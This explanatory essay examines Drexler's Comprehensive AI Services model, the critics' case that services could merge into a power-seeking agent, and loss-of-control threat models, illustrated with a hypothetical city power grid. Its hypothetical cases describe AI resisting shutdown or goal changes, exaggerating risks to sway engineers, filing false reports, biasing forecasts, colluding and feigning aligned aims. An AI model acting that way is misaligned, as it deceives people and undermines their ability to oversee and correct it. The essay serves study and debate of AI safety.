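# Could many narrow AI systems with no central planner be safe or controllable?

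## What a world of AI services would look like

Comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, is a model of how very capable artificial intelligence might arrive as a large and growing collection of systems that each do a particular job, with no single system in charge. The engineer Eric Drexler set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler thought AI was already heading this way, and he also recommended the model because he thought developers who followed it could avoid the worst dangers. Other researchers dispute that. Much of the report responds to an older picture of AI risk, which readers need to know to follow the disagreement.

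### One agent with one goal

The older picture centres on a single agent, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed two theses about what a superintelligent agent, one far more capable than any human, would do. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a machine could be more intelligent than every human and aim only to calculate the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals, called instrumental subgoals, help with nearly every final goal, so a sufficiently intelligent agent will probably pursue them whatever its final goal is. The five Bostrom names are survival, keeping the final goal unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

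The pi machine has a reason to stay on and to stop its programmers from giving it a new goal, because either change would end its calculation. More computers would mean more digits, and it could build them using the matter and energy that people depend on. The argument doesn't require malice. A modest goal also gives little protection. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only purpose is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as it expected no other action to serve its goal better.

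The worst case in Bostrom's account is the singleton, an agent with no serious rivals, which can therefore decide the world's future alone. But he adds that an agent competing with others of similar power may lose more than it gains by grabbing resources, and admits that nobody fully understands how such rivalry changes the argument.

### Drexler's alternative

Drexler started with how people develop AI systems, which is through research and development made up of many separate technical tasks, such as devising training algorithms, searching for network designs, building tests, and monitoring products in use. If AI can eventually do every human task, it can take over these too, one after another, and progress in AI will speed up. The mathematician I. J. Good had predicted such a feedback loop in the 1960s, and later writers usually placed it inside one agent that rewrote itself. In Drexler's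 model, the loop runs through an industry of tools, none of which needs to rewrite itself.

This industry produces services, which are AI systems that each deliver a bounded result for a given task, using bounded resources in bounded time. *Book Review* (2019), a Slate Star Codex essay on Drexler's report, gives the example of Google Translate and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, two separate AIs that nobody has a reason to combine. A service may still know a great deal. Drexler's favourite example is a translation system that knows chemistry, history and human motives because such knowledge improves its translations. Its job still ends when it has translated the text.

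Services can also use one another's outputs. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a system in which one service models the world, another makes plans and a third makes decisions. The collection is called "comprehensive" because it includes services that develop new services. When no existing service can do a task, the development services build one that can, so the collection as a whole can do any task, although no single service can. This is why Drexler treats the C in CAIS as equivalent to the G in AGI (artificial general intelligence), which means AI that can do any task people routinely do.

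The CAIS model includes agents, as products that people order for limited jobs. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that the term "agent" has no widely accepted definition. In a talk that preceded the report and shared its title, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) acknowledged that he had no sharp definition either, but he was content to call a system an agent if it plans, acts on the world and is best thought of as directed towards goals. By that test, a self-driving car is both an agent and a service, while the translation system is only a service.

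### A day in a city's electricity supply

A city of half a million people might depend on five AI services for its electricity. One forecasts demand, one buys power in the wholesale market, one charges and discharges the city's large batteries, one schedules repairs, and one buys spare parts. Different firms build and run the services, and each firm scores its service by its own measure: forecasting error, the cost of power, battery revenue, the number of equipment failures, or the price and delivery time of parts. Engineers in a control room watch the grid and can overrule any of the five.

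At five in the morning on a hot Tuesday in July, the forecasting service publishes its demand estimates for the day, with a peak of 620 megawatts at six in the evening. The bidding service uses them to buy power for each hour. For the evening peak, it buys 560 megawatts from power stations and 60 from the battery service, which offers a lower price than the next power station. The battery service charges the batteries between eleven and three, when solar generation makes power cheap.

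Around noon a sensor on a transformer reports a high temperature. The repair service compares the reading with records of past failures, identifies a worn cooling fan as the likely cause and books a crew for eleven at night, when the grid can run without the transformer. It sends the part number to the buying service, which compares three suppliers and orders a fan for delivery by eight. At four the afternoon is hotter than forecast, so a new estimate puts the peak at 640 megawatts and the bidding service buys 20 more. At six the city draws 580 megawatts from power stations and 60 from batteries. At eleven an engineer approves the outage and the crew installs the fan.

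No program had a plan for the city's electricity that day. Each service used what another had produced to do its own job. Drexler describes the global economy in much the same way, as a "diffuse" intelligent system. The services' aims also conflicted, because the battery owner earns more when evening prices are high and the bidding service scores better when they are low.

The day also stayed calm because the firms had written tasks with an end point, such as "Buy today's power at the lowest cost", rather than open-ended ones such as "Make money". Drexler himself warns of a system that learns by trial and error, has free access to the internet and is set to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system could bet on a fall in prices and then profit by crashing a power grid. It would not be a service in Drexler's sense, even if a firm called it a bidding service.

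### Three properties that are easy to confuse

The parts of the city's supply are narrow and share no goal, and nothing plans for the whole. Each of these three properties can hold without the other two, but they occur together so often that they look like one.

Narrowness describes what a part can do, and narrow parts can still follow a central plan. A self-driving car has separate components for seeing, planning and steering. Each is of little use for anything else, but they all follow a single route plan.

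The parts of an AI system can have different goals even when they are not narrow. Suppose a company uses one general-purpose model to propose business plans and scores it on how many survive criticism. It scores a second general-purpose model on how many faults it finds in those plans. A third program directs the contest to raise the company's profit. The proposer and the critic have opposed goals, but either could do most kinds of office work, and the third program plans for both.

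A system can lack a central planner even when its parts are general and agree completely. For example, a thousand copies of one general-purpose model might all work on the same mathematical conjecture without anything assigning the work. Each copy would pick its own approach and post its results where the others can read them.

A unified planner is a single process that sets the goal for the whole system and directs its parts towards it. An orchestrator is a program or model that splits a task and hands the pieces to other AI systems. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes an orchestrator that has to produce a financial analysis. It has one agent find news and company filings, another extract the figures and a third compute the trends, and then writes the summary itself. Its authority ends when the report is finished.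 In the city, a program that divided the job of replacing the fan between the repair and buying services would be an orchestrator until the fan was replaced. A program that ran all five services under a standing goal of its own, such as keeping the city supplied whatever the consequences, would be a unified planner, even if each service stayed as narrow as before.

A service can make plans without being a unified planner. In Drexler's later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, people set the goal and several AI systems compete to propose plans. People then choose among the proposals with the help of AI advisers, and specialised systems carry out limited pieces of the chosen plan.

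The three properties need separate evidence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that people might operate narrow agents safely if limits on the agents' abilities keep the risk small enough, but warns that narrow AIs could still collude by cooperating in ways the people responsible for them did not want. Narrowness alone therefore does not determine how the systems will act together. Most experiments with today's AI agents use general-purpose models, which *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the 2019 report neglected. If copies of such a model organise themselves without a leader, that is good evidence that coordination does not require a planner. It is much weaker evidence about narrow systems such as a battery controller and a parts buyer, which may be able to communicate only about megawatts and part numbers.

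### Safe and controllable

A system is safe if it does no catastrophic harm, and controllable if people can steer, correct and stop it. Catastrophe here means deaths on the scale of a major war or pandemic, or a lasting loss of people's power to decide their own future. A failure that left a continent without power for a winter would qualify, whether or not any machine had aimed at it, but an evening's blackout in one city would not.

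A controllable system can still be unsafe. A government could use perfectly obedient services to wreck another country's grid, and Drexler lists services helping bad actors among the risks of his own model. It is also possible for a system to be safe after people have lost control of it. After twenty years, the city's engineers may have forgotten how to run the grid by hand. They could still switch the services off, but in practice they never would, because the city would lose power. The services might nevertheless run the grid without trouble for decades. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for such outcomes, saying that permanent loss of control need not lead to extinction or catastrophe, though the result would probably be worse than it could have been.

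The city in that story lost control without any resistance from the machines. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls this passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because of competitive pressure or trust in the systems' judgement. In active loss of control, AI systems get round or oppose human oversight. The single-agent picture is about active loss, but both kinds matter for a collection of services, and passive loss can happen even if none of the systems has ambitions of its own.

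Common definitions of loss of control do not fit such a collection well. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) allows for several systems, but they must be general-purpose and operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be very costly or impossible. If the city lost control of its five narrow services as a group, neither definition would strictly apply. Researchers have begun to study the wider problem, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions recent work on "systemic loss of control".

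A system is "corrigible" if it accepts correction or shutdown by the people in charge. The battery service is corrigible if it holds its charge when an engineer orders it to, even though its owner loses revenue. Five corrigible services do not automatically make a controllable electricity supply, because the engineers must first find out which of the five to correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when many agents interact, it may be hard to identify when and how a failure occurred.

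### Four positions and five questions

Drexler argues that services can do everything people would want from a general agent, with less danger, because a system with a limited task has no use for instrumental subgoals. Others worry that services would turn into an agent. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Bostrom and the essayist Gwern fear competing developers will find general abilities too rewarding to leave out of their tools, and adds that a system of specialised tools might acquire the properties of an agent even if none of its parts had them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the possibility of a catastrophe without a planner, in which interactions between many people and many AI systems destabilise society even though each system serves its own user well. Tomašev and colleagues argue that general intelligence may first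 appear as a patchwork of less-than-general agents, and that safety will then depend on the markets, rules and oversight that govern dealings between them.

Five questions divide these positions:

1. Will AI services stay narrow and separate, or will developers merge them into general systems?
2. Can a group of AI systems pursue a goal that none of its members has?
3. Will separate agents organise themselves when nobody has told them to?
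4. Would many systems catch one another's errors, or make the same errors together?
5. Can people steer or stop a system that has no centre?

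## The case that services are safer than a single agent

Drexler accepts both of Bostrom's theses and uses the orthogonality thesis to limit the instrumental convergence thesis. Under the orthogonality thesis, even a superintelligent system can have a small, short-term goal. Survival and resources are useful mainly to an agent whose goal extends far into the future, and Bostrom's argument is about agents of that kind.

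The rest of the 2019 argument depends on four claims: that developers can build systems that do little except their task, that a collection of such systems need not become one agent, that people can keep making the important decisions, and that nobody needs the more dangerous kind of machine. Drexler supports these claims mainly with reasoning and comparisons to ordinary engineering.

### Why a bounded task gives no reason to seek power

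A narrow goal can still be unbounded. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked around 1990 that a machine built only to play the best possible game of chess could turn everything within reach into chess-playing hardware, because "the best possible game" sets no limit on time or computing. If people instead ask for a good move within three minutes on the computer the machine already has, gathering hardware only wastes the three minutes. Limits on time and computing would also stop Bostrom's paperclip maker from rechecking its count forever.

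In the city, the bidding service has until midnight to buy the day's power as cheaply as it can. Owning a power station would make power cheaper, but acquiring one takes months, and the service is scored only on today's bill. Being switched off tomorrow would not change that bill, so the service gains nothing by resisting shutdown. It could still gain from doing harm within the day. For example, a false fault report might push another buyer out of the market for an hour, which would lower the price at once. To prevent shortcuts like this, Drexler relies on how developers train the services and limit their actions.

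It is less obvious that bounded tasks can cover everything people want. The researcher Nate Soares suggested that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that cancer research consists of many tasks, including developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, allocating funds, reviewing proposals and treating patients, and that the law requires human oversight at several points. He finds it hard to imagine developers training one system to do all of this as a single job. Managing the services also divides into bounded tasks, such as asking users what they need, configuring a system, checking its results and upgrading it.

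Drexler concedes that the system as a whole may still drift towards the things on Bostrom's list. Software that people find useful stays in use, competition improves technology, and services bring in resources by selling results or sometimes by fraud. He calls these tendencies tropisms, like a plant's growth towards light or water, and thinks they are no more evidence of a will than the tendencies of an economy are. He also finds it circular to argue that such a system would turn itself into an agent to pursue survival and resources, because it would already need an agent's motives to do so. This is a good answer to the fear of a hidden will, but the drift could still do harm, since an economy can use up resources that people need without anyone having planned it.

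### Making a system do one job

Developers improve an AI system by optimisation, which means adjusting it again and again to raise its score. Writers on AI risk often treat stronger optimisation as more dangerous. Drexler argues that it can make a system safer if the score counts costs as well as results. In symbols that he does not use himself, such a score could be

score = Q − aC − bE

where Q is the quality of the result, C is the computing the system uses, E is a measure of its unintended effects on people, and a and b are weights that the developers choose. An ability that the task does not call for adds to C without adding to Q, so strong optimisation removes it. A race car cannot carry a busload of passengers and a bus will never set a speed record, because engineers have optimised each for something else. Developers can also set a well above the market price of computing, to squeeze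 out spare capacity for planning. This would guard even against schemes that nobody had thought of, since a system needs spare capacity to devise them. In Drexler's words, optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

Much of the argument depends on the weights. The firm that owns the city's battery service scores it on revenue, and if the service strains the grid, the city pays for the damage. Unless someone makes the weight b large and finds a way to measure E, stronger optimisation will only make the service better at earning money. Drexler suggests training other AI systems on large collections of text and video to predict which effects people would disapprove of. Those predictions could supply E, but they would be only as reliable as the systems' understanding of people.

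Developers also need to control systems whose workings they cannot follow. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, stores what a system has learned as numbers that people usually cannot interpret. Drexler expects this to continue and proposes that people control each system by deciding what goes in and out of it.

Developers can restrict an AI system by limiting its information. The system cannot use facts that were absent from its training and inputs, or pass them on to other systems, unless it can infer them, and nobody could deduce a Wikipedia article from physics alone. Developers can also limit memory by training a system, freezing it and starting every task from the same saved state, so that it cannot carry a plan over from one task to the next. They can also provide an outside tool for part of the work. A system that trains with a good tool tends not to develop the same ability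 internally, and a monitor can then see each time the system uses the tool and look for unusual patterns. Drexler gives the example of a system that organises food production. A request to a delivery service would be normal, but a request to a service that synthesises neurotoxins should trigger a warning.

The city's bidding service needs to receive demand forecasts and market prices and to send offers, each consisting of a price and a quantity. Without email, the names of control-room staff or any memory of previous days, it would have little means of deceiving an engineer. It also could not file the false fault report, because it can send only offers. The repair service is harder to confine because it has to read maintenance records and deal with crews.

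Drexler's translation system needs broad knowledge to translate well, so developers can't confine it by limiting its information. They have to make it safe by training it only to translate. Drexler presents these controls as options developers can choose from as they gain experience, and does not claim that any one of them is necessary or sufficient.

### Why rational parts need not form one agent

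Even if each service is safe, the collection might not be. Drexler challenges the assumption, which he had often met in informal discussions of AI safety, that a system of rational agents must itself behave as a single agent.

"Rational" has a technical meaning here. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility, where utility is a number assigned to each outcome. Drexler shows that these conditions are easy to meet, so meeting them does not imply that a system has a grand aim. A system that never acts meets them, and so does one that values all outcomes equally. So does any system that acts only once, because a single choice cannot contradict another. A translation system can draw on any amount of knowledge without having preferences about the state of the world.

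Combining such systems does not automatically produce a larger maximiser. There is no standard way to merge several agents' utilities into one, and rational agents can end up with an outcome they all like less than another they could have reached. Drexler adds the practical point that a customer of several services can put the same question to two competitors and compare the answers. He also argues that secret cooperation among varied systems would be fragile.

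These arguments show only that a group of services need not act as one agent; some groups still might. Drexler agrees that people could deliberately assemble services into a single agent. He also points out that evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors, so the unplanned emergence of harmful agent behaviour "must be a real concern". But he expects bad interactions between services to be routine, which would give researchers plenty of experience with them. In the older picture, people meet a superintelligent agent without such preparation.

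### Plans that people choose

Planning looks more like the work of an agent than any other service does. A system that designs a new power line must model the world, make long-range plans and talk to people. Bostrom warned that an advisory system with those abilities could use people as unwitting tools.

Drexler breaks engineering design into steps that separate systems could take. One system talks with customers and writes an informal description of what they want. Another turns the description into a specification with objectives and constraints. The central step repeatedly proposes, simulates and scores designs, and a shared library keeps useful results for later projects. Other systems then screen the finished designs and compare them with competing ones before anyone builds them. No system in the chain has the job of improving itself or optimising the state of the world. Human engineers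 already organise design in much the same way, and Drexler argues that putting all the steps inside one general agent would hide them without removing any.

An advisory system might still manipulate the people it advises. Suppose a system can recommend replacing an old transformer, which would save the city 10 million dollars. If it describes the risks plainly, there is a 0.3 probability that the city's engineers will agree, and if it exaggerates them, the probability is 0.9. Developers who score the system on what the city saves will reward exaggeration, because it raises the expected saving from 3 million dollars to 9 million. Drexler would instead score the advice on its expected result if people follow it. That score is 10 million dollars either way, so exaggerating doesn't raise it. He warns that this remedy could fail when developers compete for customers, because they tend to reward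 advice for being popular, and popular advice is often harmful.

Drexler doubts that competition will force people to give up the most important decisions. Speed favours machines in what he calls tactical matters, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, and a city's batteries may have to respond to a fault within a second. But strategic decisions, such as whether to build the power line, leave time to think. A system that could make an excellent decision could also offer several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could scan the list and pick one by instinct. People can also decide in advance how to react to sudden events. For example, the United States has spent decades revising a nuclear strategy that includes an immediate counterstrike. Since leaders would gain little by handing over strategic decisions, he expects them to keep making them unless someone forces them out.

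This argument is more convincing about authority than about influence. An engineer who approves the top option on every list still has the authority to refuse it, but the system that writes the list has most of the influence over what happens. A city could passively lose control this way even without pressure from competitors.

### Would anyone still build the agent?

According to Drexler, two beliefs have made general agents look unavoidable. One is that AI able to improve itself will almost inevitably become such an agent. He answers that a system would be good at building AI before it was good at anything as difficult as seizing power, and that developers would use it to speed up their ordinary work and so produce more and better services. The other belief is that a general agent would be too valuable not to build. But companies and armies want results, he argues, such as a spacecraft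 design or a disarmed opponent, and a collection of services that can create any missing service can deliver those too.

If services come before a general agent, the agent would enter a world that already had superintelligent advice and defences, and people could give those defences far more resources than the agent had. This protection depends on people having built the defences by then.

Drexler saw no compelling value in general agents, but many researchers have long dreamed of building them, and he thought they would probably succeed "unless actively prevented". He also saw no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents.

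Drexler's model includes both a prediction and a recommendation. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he called it "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The descriptive claim is that AI advances through increasingly automated research, which yields products for particular tasks, such as steering cars or recognising faces, and that this pattern can continue up to superintelligent performance. The prescriptive claim is that developers should keep to the pattern because it is safer, perhaps with the help of guidelines. Drexler considered the match fortunate, because developers adopt safety advice more readily when it fits what they already do. The two claims still need different evidence. If firms turned to general agents, the description would be wrong but the recommendation could still be right, though harder for those firms to follow. The AI researcher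 Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, was sceptical of many of its conclusions in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019).

Drexler also gives a chapter to the dangers of services. They could help people who mean harm, or build the agents that the model is supposed to make unnecessary. They could also take away people's jobs or privacy without anyone intending harm, and politicians would then have to weigh one group's legitimate interests against another's. And they could "please the people they harm", as addictive games already do.

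Drexler's most serious concession for a world without a planner is that linked services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody designed. He says the conditions for avoiding this need further study. He wants some researchers to design stable, transparent systems, and others to study agents so that engineers can recognise the conditions in which one might form. He also thinks it possible, or even likely, that people will deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals such as making money, and he considers these a particularly difficult problem.

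Routine updates could cause the problem in the city's electricity supply. Each day's battery task ends at midnight, but suppose the firm tries several versions of the service every month and keeps whichever earned the most. It would keep a version that happened to hold back power on hot evenings and so raised the price of the power it did sell. After enough rounds, the service could behave as if it had a long-term aim of controlling the market, although no day's task included such an aim.

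### After large language models

Drexler had imagined specialised systems for specialised jobs. A month after his 2019 report appeared, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. By 2023 a single such model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler reassessed his argument that year.

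He found that parts of it had held up well. The new models had acquired broad knowledge without acting in the world, which supported his separation of learning from doing. But they had also put many abilities into one system, which weakened his claim that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. General agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought, and he again expected people to build them. A language model might have no goals of its own but could still, if prompted, play an agent that does, even one planning world conquest. He expected the main threat to be careless, power-hungry or malicious people.

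Later language models weakened the claim about optimisation most. In 2019 Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path", because developers would remove an ability that cost money and did not improve translation. But a language model that a firm uses only for translation can often plan a route as well. Developers found they could adapt one general model to many jobs, so they left the unused abilities in. Drexler replied that general abilities can support focused roles, because developers can fit a general model to a job with extra training or instructions.

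Drexler built his 2023 open agency model on this idea. The model separates proposing plans from carrying them out, a division he kept in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. Separate models criticise and compare the proposals, and the agents that carry out the chosen plan work in small steps, with schedules and budgets. Independent monitors check the results, and people revise the plan. He recommends this for long projects that need many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. For driving a car or playing a board game, he thinks a single agent may be efficient and cause no trouble.

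Drexler argues that several familiar dangers are easier to manage with separate services than with a single agent. A planning model treats its goal as part of its instructions, which people can rewrite, while an agent with a fixed goal may defend it against change. The model's proposals must be in a form that other systems can carry out, and reviewers can reject a poorly explained plan, whereas an agent's plan may stay hidden inside it. People can also keep correcting a group of limited systems for years, but they might get only one chance to set a dominant agent's goals. Drexler admits that dangerous agents could still emerge elsewhere. Stopping them would require systems that together make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve, and perhaps more cooperation than people can easily manage.

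The open agency model divides work into roles, and Drexler says that very capable general models could fill any or all of them. Safety then depends more on the limits placed on each model and less on the model's narrow abilities. If the budget limits and permissions on a narrow battery controller fail, it can still do little except charge and discharge batteries, but a general model in the same role may be able to write software or deceive an engineer. Experiments on general-purpose models in assigned roles are therefore direct evidence about open agencies, but only indirect evidence about the narrow services Drexler described in 2019.

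Drexler's related essay *Role Architectures* gives a reason to think fixed roles help even when the models are general. A public chatbot has to behave well whatever anyone types into it, which is very hard to ensure. A model in a fixed role, with specified inputs and a short list of permitted actions, has to behave well in far fewer situations. The benefit shrinks as firms widen the list of actions to make the model more useful.

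By June 2025, Drexler was writing in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that even being a generalist "becomes a specialized role". *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later retrospective on the newsletter's first 27 essays, compares this division of roles among AI systems to a human institution. Nobody who works on a spacecraft understands all of it, but it still reaches the Moon because people divide the work and check one another. Drexler thinks AI systems would fit such roles better than people do, since people bring their own ambitions to work.

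The retrospective also develops Drexler's explanation of why people expect AI to want power. Animals that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so every intelligence that people knew before AI had a drive to survive. Developers select AI models for how well they do tasks, and the training objective doesn't include the model's own survival. A model can reason about goals and act on them, but he sees this as a skill it has learned for its tasks. He made this case earlier, in the November 2025 essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, whose title he admits leaves out important qualifications. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an essay by a long-time reader, describes the rejection of anthropomorphism (thinking of machines as people) as a cornerstone of Drexler's view, and it was already central in 2019.

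*Framework for a Hypercapable World* accepts that a system that persistently pursued an unbounded goal would tend to seek resources and protect itself. Drexler maintains, as he did in 2019, that high intelligence does not require such goals and that developers can avoid them. He describes the remaining risks as engineering and governance problems. They include systems that exploit flaws in their scoring and systems that only appear to share their developers' aims. These problems may still be large, and the last is close to what Bostrom feared.

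Drexler has changed what he claims for the argument more than the argument itself. In 2019 he offered the services model mainly as a description of where AI was going. In the retrospective he starts from good outcomes and works backwards to what they would require. He argues that people can build superintelligent AI in this form, but does not predict that they will. He still believes that practice is moving toward the model, and cites the spread of orchestration and of systems with many components.

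## The case that services would turn into an agent

Several of Drexler's critics accept that services will probably come before any general agent, but they doubt that the services would stay bounded and separate for long. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who read drafts of the 2019 report and argued about it with Drexler by email, reduced the dispute to two questions. The first is whether advanced AI will consist of modules whose interactions people can follow or of opaque systems whose parts are blended together. The second is whether such opaque systems would have long-term goals. Shah disagreed with Drexler about the first and wasn't sure how far they differed on the second.

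Whether a system is modular is a separate question from whether it would seek power. A blended system may be hard to inspect but have no goal that power would serve, and a set of clearly separated modules may be dangerous because one of them has a long-term goal. Critics have described four routes from services to a dangerous agent, and some weaken Drexler's case much more than others.

### Integrated systems may outperform separate services

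Shah's main evidence was the success of end-to-end training, in which developers train one network to go from raw input to final result, without designing a part for each step. By 2019 this had beaten more structured methods in computer vision and language processing, and was starting to do so in robotics. Shah concluded that, given enough data, computing power and model size, an integrated system would outperform a collection of services on any particular task.

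Two years later Shah refined the claim, arguing that the harder the task, the more data and computing an integrated system needs to outperform a structured one. At any given time, people would use structured systems for the hardest tasks they could manage, replace them with integrated ones as computing grew, and build new structured systems for even harder tasks. Shah expected this pattern to last until human-level AI and a little beyond. The claim covers only situations like those in training, and Shah agreed with Drexler that structured systems cope better with unfamiliar ones.

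Drexler thinks the unified agent looks simple only because its mechanism is hidden. If an agent can combine chemistry with planning, something inside it must connect the two, and engineers could use the same mechanism to connect two services. He also doubts that anyone could train a general system end to end, because driving a car and making witty conversation have different inputs, outputs and measures of success. Separate parts can also learn from more settings. A system trained only on roads will rarely see a child run after a ball, but a general model of human behaviour could learn about that from playgrounds.

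In the emails, Drexler added that fields such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek have few direct links, and that this reflects the tasks, not human minds. Shah suspected instead that people divide large tasks into parts because their brains are too small to do anything else, but admitted not knowing how to argue for it.

Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* uses its own writing as an example of a task that is hard to divide among services. Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, draw on wide background knowledge and revise that impression while writing. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas and another write the essay. Ngo also points out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, so developers may find it cheaper to build those faculties once. Ngo allows that general AI could have modules, but objects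 to requiring modules whose roles people can understand, because learned arrangements have often outperformed designed ones.

Drexler's reply about hidden mechanism is a good one, but he allows services to exchange learned numerical codes and to train together when they often work together. Shah answered that the more tightly people connect services this way, the less they can tell what information each one has or what it is doing.

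The city's electricity supply shows how this could happen. Suppose the firms train the forecasting and bidding services together to minimise the power bill, and the bidding service buys whatever amount the forecast gives. Each megawatt of shortfall costs 200 dollars in last-minute purchases, and each megawatt of excess wastes 50 dollars. The cheapest policy is to buy enough to cover demand on 200 / (200 + 50) = 0.8 of similar days. Training will therefore raise the "forecast" to a level that demand exceeds on only one day in five. The bill falls, but the engineers no longer have an unbiased estimate of demand, even though nobody decided to mislead them.

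Another kind of integration is letting the system that makes a decision also carry it out. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues against relying on "tool AIs", which only supply information while people approve and carry out every action. Part of the argument is economic. If a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked from moves the program suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

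That history is a problem for Drexler's expectation that leaders will keep control by choosing from a list of excellent options. But chess has an agreed measure of success. When a city decides whether to build a power line, the answer depends partly on what its residents want, and a leader who overrules the system on that point isn't necessarily making an error.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns better if it can choose what to study, how long to compute and which experiments to run. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Shah answered that separate services can do this work of improving AI systems. Choosing training examples is also a very limited kind of action, far short of steering the world's future. Gwern's argument is therefore a stronger objection to keeping people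 in every decision than to services, since Drexler counts some agents as services.

If integrated systems replace separate services, people lose the ability to inspect what passes between services, and with it many of the controls Drexler proposed. But an integrated system can still have a task with a fixed end time. Shah thought it reasonable to expect integrated systems to specialise in bounded tasks and not to search for long-term plans. Integration alone would limit how long some of the safeguards last, and would not refute the argument about bounded goals.

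### Someone could build an agent before the defences are ready

Drexler expects people to build general agents eventually, so his plan depends on the world being ready for them. In what he calls "unopposed preparation", superintelligent services would first compete to design attacks and defences in simulations that favour the attacker. People would then install the best defences, and other services would watch for dangerous physical capabilities and block them. An agent that arrived later might be enormously capable by today's standards but still unable to overpower everyone else. Drexler admits this is an abstract sketch.

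Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, asked Shah how there would be time for all this, since someone could connect several services into an agent, or order them to design one, as soon as the services were good enough. Drexler says people would have little reason to do this, because services could already supply whatever they want. Dai replied that some people would do it for a chance to take over the world before the defences were ready.

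Shah suggested that Drexler might not expect an agent to be much more capable than the services around it. Dai asked why, in that case, the report describes special defences against agents. Dai's best guess was that Drexler expected general agents to require conceptual breakthroughs that services did not. The report does say this, but most of the sections Shah recommended argue only that agents would not come before services, which doesn't show that they would come much later. Drexler himself says that services would lower the barriers to building an agent.

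Shah then gave his own reason to expect a delay. The methods of 2019 produced systems that optimised over limited periods, and nobody knew how to train a system to plan for the very long term. Connecting bounded services would not obviously change this. One service could think for an hour and write a plan, and another could carry out the plan's next step. Together they would be generally intelligent, but Shah said they would have no instrumental subgoals.

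Dai's counterexample was a plan to cure cancer. A planner that stops after an hour could still write a plan that deceives people who might interfere, or even causes human extinction. A person could read the plan and reject it, but someone in a hurry might remove the human review and have the planner write directly for machines. Shah conceded the point, but thought the dangerous subgoals would be easier to deal with because they would be in the plan and not in the service. Shah could not say exactly why this would help. *Drexler on AI Risk*, an early review of the report, also found it hard to say how services would handle the cancer example.

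This exchange exposes a gap in the argument about bounded tasks, since limiting how long a service thinks does not limit how far its plan reaches. Drexler's planning proposals also have people and competing systems review each plan, so his case depends on that review as well as on the limit.

*Tools want to become agents* suggests that a planning system might itself propose becoming an agent. A good plan makes the best use of everything its owner has, including the planning system, so the best plan the system can find may be to let it act directly. This could happen without the system having any ambition, as long as its owner accepts the recommendation.

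Dai also worried that dangerous services could arrive before protective ones, because protective services may need broad judgement about people and society, while dangerous ones may need only technical skill in a narrow field. Ngo thought this was a good point. If Dai is right, even a long period of services without agents might not give people the tools they need to prepare.

Ngo expected agents to overtake services eventually, because they would be more efficiently organised and would work harder at improving themselves. Shah replied that people could use services to control new agents if the delay were long enough. Ngo thought this unlikely, because it would take very good global coordination. Ngo also argued that if agents are ten times as dangerous as services, they are the bigger threat whenever the chance that people ever build them exceeds one in ten. Shah accepted the arithmetic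 but disputed Ngo's conclusion. Shah put the chance of controlling new agents this way at perhaps 5 per cent, but called the number completely made up.

Shah accepted that the question of timing was crucial and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone. The services could still have been safe until someone built an agent this way, but their safety would no longer protect anyone after that, and on Dai's view the period of protection might be very short. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* adds that general agents pose the same problem, since people who could build a well-behaved one could probably build a badly behaved one by the same methods. It quotes Drexler's later remark that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

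### Services could come under one goal step by step

An agent could also form from the services themselves, through a series of decisions that each look sensible. Ngo imagines a company where one AI system proposes strategy and another carries it out, and the chief executive can no longer improve on the work of either. The company saves money by removing the executive. As more companies do this, separate systems merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

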